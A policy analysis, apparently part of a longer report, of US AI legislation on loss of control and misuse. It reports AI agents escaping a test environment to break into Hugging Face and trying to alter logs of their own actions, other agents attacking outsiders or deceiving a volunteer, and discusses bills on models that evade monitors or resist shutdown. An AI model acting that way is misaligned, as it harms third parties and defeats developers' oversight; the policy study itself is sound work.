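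Deception is the only one of the four that can count before anyone is harmed. It counts only if it occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

All the incidents happened during tests, but the exclusion for evaluations doesn't cover everything that happens in a test, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not whether agents would tamper with the company's own logs, which they tried to do. OpenAI could reply that covering one's tracks is a normal part of hacking, so a test that elicits one will elicit the other. But the more natural reading is that the exclusion covers tests of deception, such as a staged chance to disable a monitor, and leaves everything else reportable.

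The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Hundreds of agents had cooperated in attacking a real company without human direction, which is a reason to think the risk was higher than anyone had assumed. But they did limited damage, and they were running without the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products. The statute does not specify how large an increase is "material", and the developer makes the first judgment.

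The other cases fit the provision less well. Anthropic's models attacked outsiders, but according to the published accounts they did not deceive Anthropic to do so. In AISI's tests, an agent deceived a volunteer, whom the provision does not protect. SB 53 therefore probably required no report on these cases, and at most it arguably required one on the break-in at Hugging Face. The main reason is that nobody was hurt. If someone had died, the fact that it happened during a test would not by itself have excused a company from reporting it.

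California's legislators amended SB 53 to limit some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it works badly for loss of control, because an AI's escape that does no harm may be the best warning anyone gets. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

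The companies disclosed the incidents anyway. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so OpenAI may also have filed one that outsiders cannot see. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

### Floors and ceilings

When Congress passes a law on a subject that states already regulate, it can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter requirements, or a ceiling, which does not.

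Let *f* be the strictness of the federal rule and *s* that of the strictest state. A developer that operates nationwide then faces

- max(*f*, *s*) under a floor
- *f* under a ceiling.

If the federal strictness *f* is 2 and the state strictness *s* is 5, the developer faces a strictness of 5 under a federal floor and 2 under a federal ceiling. A ceiling therefore weakens the rules whenever *f* is less than *s*. Congress can even leave *f* at zero, by forbidding the states to regulate something that the federal statute does not regulate itself.

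States also preempt their own cities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law reserves the regulation of AI to the state, so Chicago cannot add its own rules. But the same Illinois act also sets safety rules.

### Preemption without a safety rule

The first big attempt at federal preemption came in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The moratorium would not have replaced those laws with any federal duty on frontier developers. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed on a five-year version that exempted state laws on child safety and on copying people's voices and likenesses. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

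The failed compromise would have let states keep narrow rules, such as their deepfake laws, but made broader laws like SB 53 unenforceable. All three frontier laws came after that vote and might not exist if it had gone the other way.

President Trump tried again that autumn. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes his demand in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. An executive order followed a month later. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked indirectly. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It also asked for a legislative proposal that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or the government's own use of AI.

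That list has no exception for laws on loss of control. The White House's recommendations to Congress, published in March 2026, kept the same division. They would have let states protect children and enforce general laws against fraud, but not regulate how companies develop AI. They also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Together, these recommendations would have restricted state laws on loss of control while leaving almost no other rules to address it.

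The administration could also influence state legislation without Congress. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that it put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. If a governor or party leader drops a bill under that pressure, the bill is blocked as surely as if a federal statute had overridden it, but such cases are harder to count.

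Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking abilities. Until then, he writes, the White House had dismissed national security concerns about AI and had mainly tried to preempt state safety laws.

### The June draft

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating AI development for three years and, in exchange, create federal safeguards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists these as transparency and incident-reporting duties, whistleblower protections, and independent organisations to verify what developers do.

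A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, up from about $15 million. The funding matters because a federal duty to report incidents is of little use if nobody in government can interpret the reports.

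Several safety groups liked the draft's federal safety provisions but rejected its preemption of state laws. Roll Call (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's attention to loss of control but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In the terms above, he wanted *f* to be at least as large as *s*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because the preemption was so sweeping.

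He objects to the draft's breadth. A ban on regulating AI development can reach far beyond catastrophic risk, so the draft would have removed state rules on some subjects without replacing them with federal ones. On loss of control, the draft would have replaced state rules with federal ones, and it was much better than the moratorium.

### The case for one standard

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan acknowledge that many state efforts "reflect serious work". They argue that AI's risks cross state lines, and that rules for a technology this important have to survive changes of Congress and president, so both parties must write them. Obernolte's office adds that a uniform standard gives developers clear rules and prevents a state-by-state patchwork.

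The point about borders is strong. OpenAI's agents attacked a company for reasons unrelated to which state it was in, and a state emergency office is an odd place to send the only official report of such an event. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and export controls, and it can negotiate with other countries.

The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI law in general, because the three states copied one another. Some differences remain. New York requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and only Illinois requires audits. But a company that meets the strictest version of each duty will mostly satisfy all three states.

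SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let state officials designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies the state one, though New York still requires a copy of the report. Congress could therefore create a single national incident-reporting system without preempting state law.

One objection to a federal ceiling is that it would stop states from adding requirements later. Illinois mandated audits less than a year after California had passed a law without them. A permanent ceiling enacted in 2025 would have blocked those audits, and one enacted in 2027 would block whatever a state might want to add after the next break-in. Congress could raise its own standard instead, but by the time three states had passed frontier safety laws, it had passed none.

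Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise even with every branch of the federal government involved. State laws therefore also give supporters of a federal safety law more to offer the industry, which would have much less to gain from a federal law if there were no state laws to preempt.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in late July, days after OpenAI's break-in became public. In announcing it, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan cited an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" as an example of what companies should not keep private. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

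The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of California's definitions, but it counts "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident even if no one dies or gets hurt.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| When developers must report loss of control | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury | Whenever it happens |
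| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable grounds to believe it happened | Same as RAISE |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | About every 3 months | About every 3 months | About every 3 months |
| Outside checks | Company describes its own use of third parties | Company describes its own use of third parties | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies |
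| Power to halt a model | No | No | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |

Under this bill, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the break-in by July 23, three days after tracing it to its agents. Anthropic's cases are less certain because the bill does not define "loss of control". Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and a company that believed this could have concluded it had nothing to report. Defining the term to include any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would remove most of the doubt.

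The federal bill also has much stronger enforcement powers. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These powers address the case of a dangerous agent that has no customers, which none of the five narrow remedies does reliably.

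But the order is available only for risks of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it might not have applied to the agents at Hugging Face. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. For example, a future president would need Congress to change the law before using export controls for that purpose.

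Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier to assess them, including their internal use of AI, at least every six months. The verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, not only whether the company has followed its own framework. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, but could lose their licences if models they approved proved unsafe.

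In August, Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted even this bill to go further and explicitly require developers to contain their models. The bill as introduced relies on the assumption that verifiers will look for containment. An explicit requirement would be the most direct response to the summer incidents, since an audit of a framework that never mentions sealed networks may not detect that a network is unsealed.

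### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the preemption. States could still enforce criminal and consumer protection laws against people who use AI, protect minors from harmful content, require age checks and set rules for their own agencies.

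This narrowing won over at least one critic, the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill because it leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In effect, the states would keep the narrow remedies and give up the broader rules, as they would have under the failed compromise of 2025. Unlike that compromise, the FRONTIER Act would replace the broader rules with federal ones, and its incident reporting rules are better than the states'.

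The bill is worse in some other respects. SB 53 and the RAISE Act specifically require frameworks to deal with models that circumvent oversight. The bill's framework requirements omit this, although they do cover the decision to use a model internally, and the Commerce Department could add the oversight requirement by regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that whistleblowers, whom the June draft had protected, would have no channel for reporting violations.

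The bill does not delay preemption, so states would have to stop enforcing their laws as soon as it passed. But developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. A break-in during those months could fall under neither state nor federal reporting rules.

The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so the department can narrow the bill's coverage but not widen it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the federal duties. States could not fill the gap, because the ban on state rules applies to AI developers of any size. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, reviews the state's definitions every year and can recommend widening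 or narrowing them.

The June draft would have ended preemption after three years. The FRONTIER Act sets no end date and does not make preemption depend on the federal duties staying in force. Companies have challenged other disclosure laws as violations of free speech. If a court struck down the bill's transparency duties on that ground and left the rest standing, states would still be barred from imposing their own, a result no legislator had voted for. The bill could prevent this with a clause that ends preemption on any subject where the federal duty lapses, or one that delays preemption until the federal duty begins.

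Congress could solve most of these problems by amending the bill to set a minimum standard and leave stronger state laws in force. California could keep requiring frameworks to cover models that evade oversight, Illinois could keep its audits, and states could regulate developers below the federal thresholds. Someone would still have to decide which laws are stronger, and they would have to compare them duty by duty, because SB 53 is weaker than the federal bill on reporting but stronger on frameworks.

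A federal floor would also reopen negotiations over the bill, because Obernolte wants a uniform standard and a floor would let states exceed it. For anyone mainly worried about loss of control, the bill would clearly be better with a floor. Without one, it is a close call whether the bill would improve on current state law. It probably would if the federal duties took effect on time and survived in court, but it would leave less protection than before if they did not.

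## What lawmakers did after misuse events and after agents broke out of tests

If narrow laws displace broader ones, the effect should be visible in what governments did after AI caused harm. The table covers five events and California's 2024 legislative session. No single event prompted that session, but the same governor considered both narrow and broad bills from it.

| Event | Kind of harm | Measures proposed | Measures enacted by early December 2026 | Time taken |
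|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls, autumn 2023 | Misuse | TAKE IT DOWN Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act | About 19 months |
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | Misuse | QUIET Act on AI robocalls | Federal ruling that an existing law covers AI voices | 18 days for the ruling |
| California session, 2024 | Both | SB 1047; deepfake and labelling bills | Deepfake and labelling laws; later SB 53 | Narrow laws the same year, SB 53 a year later |
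| Grok images, December 2025 | Misuse | DEFIANCE Act; EU ban on nudification apps | EU ban only | 11 months until the ban applied |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Loss of control | AI Kill Switch Act, FRONTIER Act, Stop Rogue AI Act | No federal law; voluntary guidance | First bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks since October 2026 | Misuse | Calls for new security rules | No federal law; guidance for defenders | About two months so far |

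Congress has passed only one of the federal bills in the table. Officials who already had the power to act were much faster. The Federal Communications Commission ruled 18 days after the Biden robocall that a 1991 law on robocalls covers AI voices. The QUIET Act would add disclosure duties and higher penalties, but two years after the call, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as only introduced.

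### California's veto and what followed

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes and AI labels. On September 29 he vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote.

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The attorney general could have sued developers that disobeyed. SB 53 relies mainly on published plans and incident reports, with no shutdown duty or ban on risky releases.

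In his message vetoing SB 1047, the best-known AI bill of 2024, Governor Newsom pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. At first sight, those bills seem to have displaced SB 1047, since it would have been harder to veto without them.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not argue that the deepfake laws made the bill unnecessary, and he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He asked a group of academics to help design something better. Their June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 contains all three.

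That objection can't fully explain the veto either, because SB 53 also singles out models by the computing power used to train them. The bigger change was that SB 53 demanded less. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The veto was therefore probably about how strict the bill should be, and it led to a year's delay and a weaker law. A governor who wanted something much milder than SB 1047 would have vetoed it whether or not the state had deepfake laws.

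The timing of the signings and vetoes is weaker evidence than it seems, because California's governor must sign or veto most of the year's bills by a single deadline, at the end of September in election years. Decisions on unrelated subjects therefore always bunch together.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Within about a day, he also signed 13 bills on children's online safety. This is evidence against the idea that passing narrow laws uses up a governor's willingness to regulate AI.

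Newsom still did not ask for or get everything in SB 1047. LaCasse (2026) notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that neither new law requires developers to have a "kill switch".

The narrow laws of 2024 were also vulnerable to legal challenge. Three days after the veto, a federal judge blocked one of the election deepfake laws that Newsom had just signed. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that courts have blocked such laws in California and Hawaii because they are so broad that they could discourage parody and satire, which the US Constitution protects.

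### Two deepfake bills, one law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the best example of a narrow law that passed easily. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it in May. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* lists some of its more than 120 supporters, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and X as well as police and victims' groups. The first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for it, and the president praised it in a speech to Congress.

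Even so, the sponsors had to introduce the bill twice. The Senate approved it unanimously in the previous Congress, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes, without opposition in July 2024, but the bill died in the House. The Senate passed it again on January 13, 2026, two weeks after Grok began generating images that undressed people on request. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, the House has kept the bill "at the desk" ever since. It has not gone to a committee, and House leaders could call a vote at short notice.

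Paris Hilton, herself a victim of such images, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for that vote (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026)). Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the sponsors will have to start a third time if the House does not act before it leaves in December.

The delay may have nothing to do with AI. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report that Republican leaders held the bill back so that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its best-known supporter in the House, could not claim a success before a possible run for president. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, so it could be wrong. But the bill, which no senator opposed, has gone almost 11 months without a vote, and a lack of public support is not a plausible reason.

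Narrow remedies are therefore easy to write and vote for, but they can still be hard to pass. In the House, the majority's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and they can hold up a popular bill as easily as a controversial one.

This also weakens one version of the displacement argument, that narrow bills use up the time broader ones need. The DEFIANCE Act took almost no time, because the Senate passed it through a procedure that skips debate when nobody objects, and the House has not spent any time on it. The constraint in Congress was its leaders' willingness to hold a vote.

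### The bills that were ready in July

OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Both bills concern AI systems and the companies that build them, not longer sentences for hackers.

Lawmakers could move this quickly because most of the work already existed. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on sponsor Ted Lieu's website has a drafting stamp from July 13, a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft published in June. Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced an AI incident reporting bill in late June (Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*). Senator Mark Warner had also proposed that the National Security Agency test the most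 powerful models before release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

This supports the theory that lawmakers respond to a shock with whatever remedies are ready, but it counts against the assumption that only narrow ones will be ready. Several broader rules were also ready in July 2026 because people had spent the spring writing them.

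Concern about human hackers, along with concern about rogue agents, helped make the case for one of them. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) justifies the bill by citing the break-in at Hugging Face and the hacking abilities that led the government to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

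Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts. They would have 15 days to report any of these events:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
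- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Of the four events, only the one defined by casualties or damage requires actual harm, and its thresholds are far below the 50 casualties and $1 billion that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. After any of the four, the homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

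Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so even the smaller fine could exceed that revenue.

The bill's weak point is that the four events don't count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not trigger the emergency powers. Lieu's office nevertheless says that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

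The bill's definitions offer a counterargument, since red-teaming has to take place "in a controlled environment" and OpenAI's environment arguably stopped being controlled on July 8, when the agents reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its agents were still taking a structured test. The drafters probably wanted to avoid punishing companies for discovering bad behaviour in a test, which is sensible. They could keep that protection and still cover a break-in by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

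The bill would have barely applied to other known cases. Anthropic's and AISI's incidents also happened in tests. Amazon's coding agent caused its outage during ordinary work, but it was pursuing its assigned goal of fixing a bug, and only its method was unintended. A definition of loss of control that covers goals but not methods may miss the most common kind of accident.

A kill switch also may not have helped much in July, when OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to stop. A guaranteed off switch matters more for future systems that resist being turned off, but it would not stop a model that had copied itself to someone else's servers.

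Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't pass by then, he will help set the agenda in January, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. The bill concerns organisations with agents running on their networks. Many do not know how many agents they have, who built them or what those agents can access.

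The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), an organisation following the standards would keep a running inventory of its agents, verify who operates each one, monitor them in real time and be able to withdraw an agent's access at any moment.

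Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would cover tamper-proof logs. Such logs would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to comply, and CISA would help federal agencies apply the standards.

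The Stop Rogue AI Act's title overstates what the bill would do. If Congress passed it, voters could reasonably think that agents like OpenAI's were now under control, but OpenAI would have to follow the standards only if it wanted certain government contracts. In Gottheimer's press release, an endorsement from the security company Palo Alto Networks calls the bill the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act". That name is more accurate, and its appearance there suggests that the sponsors chose the more dramatic title late in the process.

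The bill's corporate supporters also include GoDaddy and Infoblox, which manage internet addresses and might sell the tools that identify agents. Their support illustrates how a modest rule can create businesses with an interest in more regulation, though it is no reason to distrust the bill. The bill had not become law by early December.

### Guidance in place of law

Congress came closest to a compromise in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, drew wide attention when he resigned. LaCasse, citing Semafor, describes talks on a bipartisan safety bill between Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Klobuchar and Cruz had also led the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Passing that narrow law evidently did not satisfy them, and they may have learned from it that they could work together.

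The talks did not produce a law before the November election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. No senator had objected to the DEFIANCE Act, so the narrow remedy was easier to pass, at least in the Senate.

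The White House chose voluntary measures. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors. In mid-October, CISA and the National Security Agency led the release of advice on sealing test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

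The advice deals with the weakness behind the summer incidents, but developers don't have to follow it. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The accord, signed by most of the leading companies, is the sort of programme that lowered demand for strict rules in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. It is hard to tell whether the accord had the same effect, because the president had opposed regulation before anyone signed and many Democrats still wanted it afterwards.

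The election probably matters more. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters gave lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and any bill that has not passed by then must start again, whether it is about deepfakes or rogue agents.

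Lieu is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lori Trahan's office published a summary on November 19 of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave in place state laws that are more protective. This change would remove one of the main objections to the bill, but the sponsors had not published the new text by the end of November.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

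While Congress was discussing agents that escaped from tests, criminals were using other agents in cyberattacks. CISA announced on November 30 that it had dealt with "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software such as Artex and Cairn in which AI agents automate stages of an attack. Many of these tools are sold or shared for testing a network's defences.

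CISA would not say how many federal agencies the attacks affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Several departments reported security incidents that autumn, but nobody has shown that AI played a part in all of them. Officials attributed most of the technology outages in the same weeks to technical faults.

This misuse event was national in scale, so it is a fair test of the prediction that misuse leads to narrow laws. So far it has mostly led to advice. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that CISA found changes in the speed and scale of the attacks, but not in the attackers' basic techniques or the flaws they exploit. The FBI promoted a six-step programme called Countershift to help organisations prepare for intrusions and report them faster. On December 5 the FBI warned that such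 campaigns had been under way since at least October, and urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities and watch for suspicious network activity.

*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests or charges. Heavier penalties are therefore an unpromising response, because they deter little when punishment is so unlikely.

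Members of Congress have begun to treat the attacks and the escapes as one subject. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a December 2 hearing where Democrats wanted new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Enforcing those laws would help mainly against human hackers, since they rarely apply to an agent that no one told to attack.

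Congress had only two months and spent much of that time on an election. Narrow bills may still follow in 2027. Unlike most narrow remedies, the advice also helps against agents acting on their own.

### What the state counts can show

States have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and enacted almost 150.

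Nearly all states now prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent, and more than half restrict deceptive AI-generated material in election campaigns or require a disclaimer on it. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI safety laws. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, so at most two of the roughly 150 AI laws that states passed that year were frontier safety laws.

A gap this wide would exist even if narrow laws had never displaced broader ones. A deepfake offence is cheap to enforce because the police and courts already exist. It also has few organised opponents, as company support for the TAKE IT DOWN Act shows. A frontier law needs officials who can understand a safety framework, and it faces opposition from some of the richest companies in the world. In 2026 it also faced pressure from the White House.

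Public opinion probably explains less of the gap. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI systems. Polls that describe a safeguard without mentioning its drawbacks tend to find high support, but this result doesn't suggest that voters object to broader rules. Deepfake laws also have support from victims in every state, who can tell a committee what happened to them.

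States also have less need to copy each other's frontier laws than each other's deepfake laws. A state prosecutor can't charge someone under another state's deepfake law, so each state needs its own. But when California makes OpenAI publish a safety framework, people in Ohio can read it too, and any safer testing that results also protects them. Three frontier laws may therefore provide a larger share of the protection that state laws can offer than three deepfake laws would.

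One might hope to detect displacement by checking whether states with deepfake laws are less likely to pass frontier laws. All three frontier states already had laws on sexual deepfakes, which seems to count against it. But there is almost nothing to compare them with. Suppose that 47 of the 50 states have such a law and that the three frontier laws had landed on states at random. The chance that all three would land among the 47 is

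(47 × 46 × 45) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.83

The observed pattern would be likely if deepfake laws had no effect, but also if they had a moderate effect in either direction.

The records of individual politicians are a little more informative. Lieu introduced his fraud bill eight months before the AI Kill Switch Act. Klobuchar and Cruz worked on deepfakes before a general safety bill, and Newsom signed both narrow and broad laws. None of the four seems to have lost interest in broader rules after working on a narrow one.

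But these politicians are among those who care most about AI. Displacement is more likely among the hundreds of others who voted for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and who may have felt they had done something about AI and turned to other subjects. Legislators don't usually explain why they never got to a second bill, so the record would contain little evidence of displacement.
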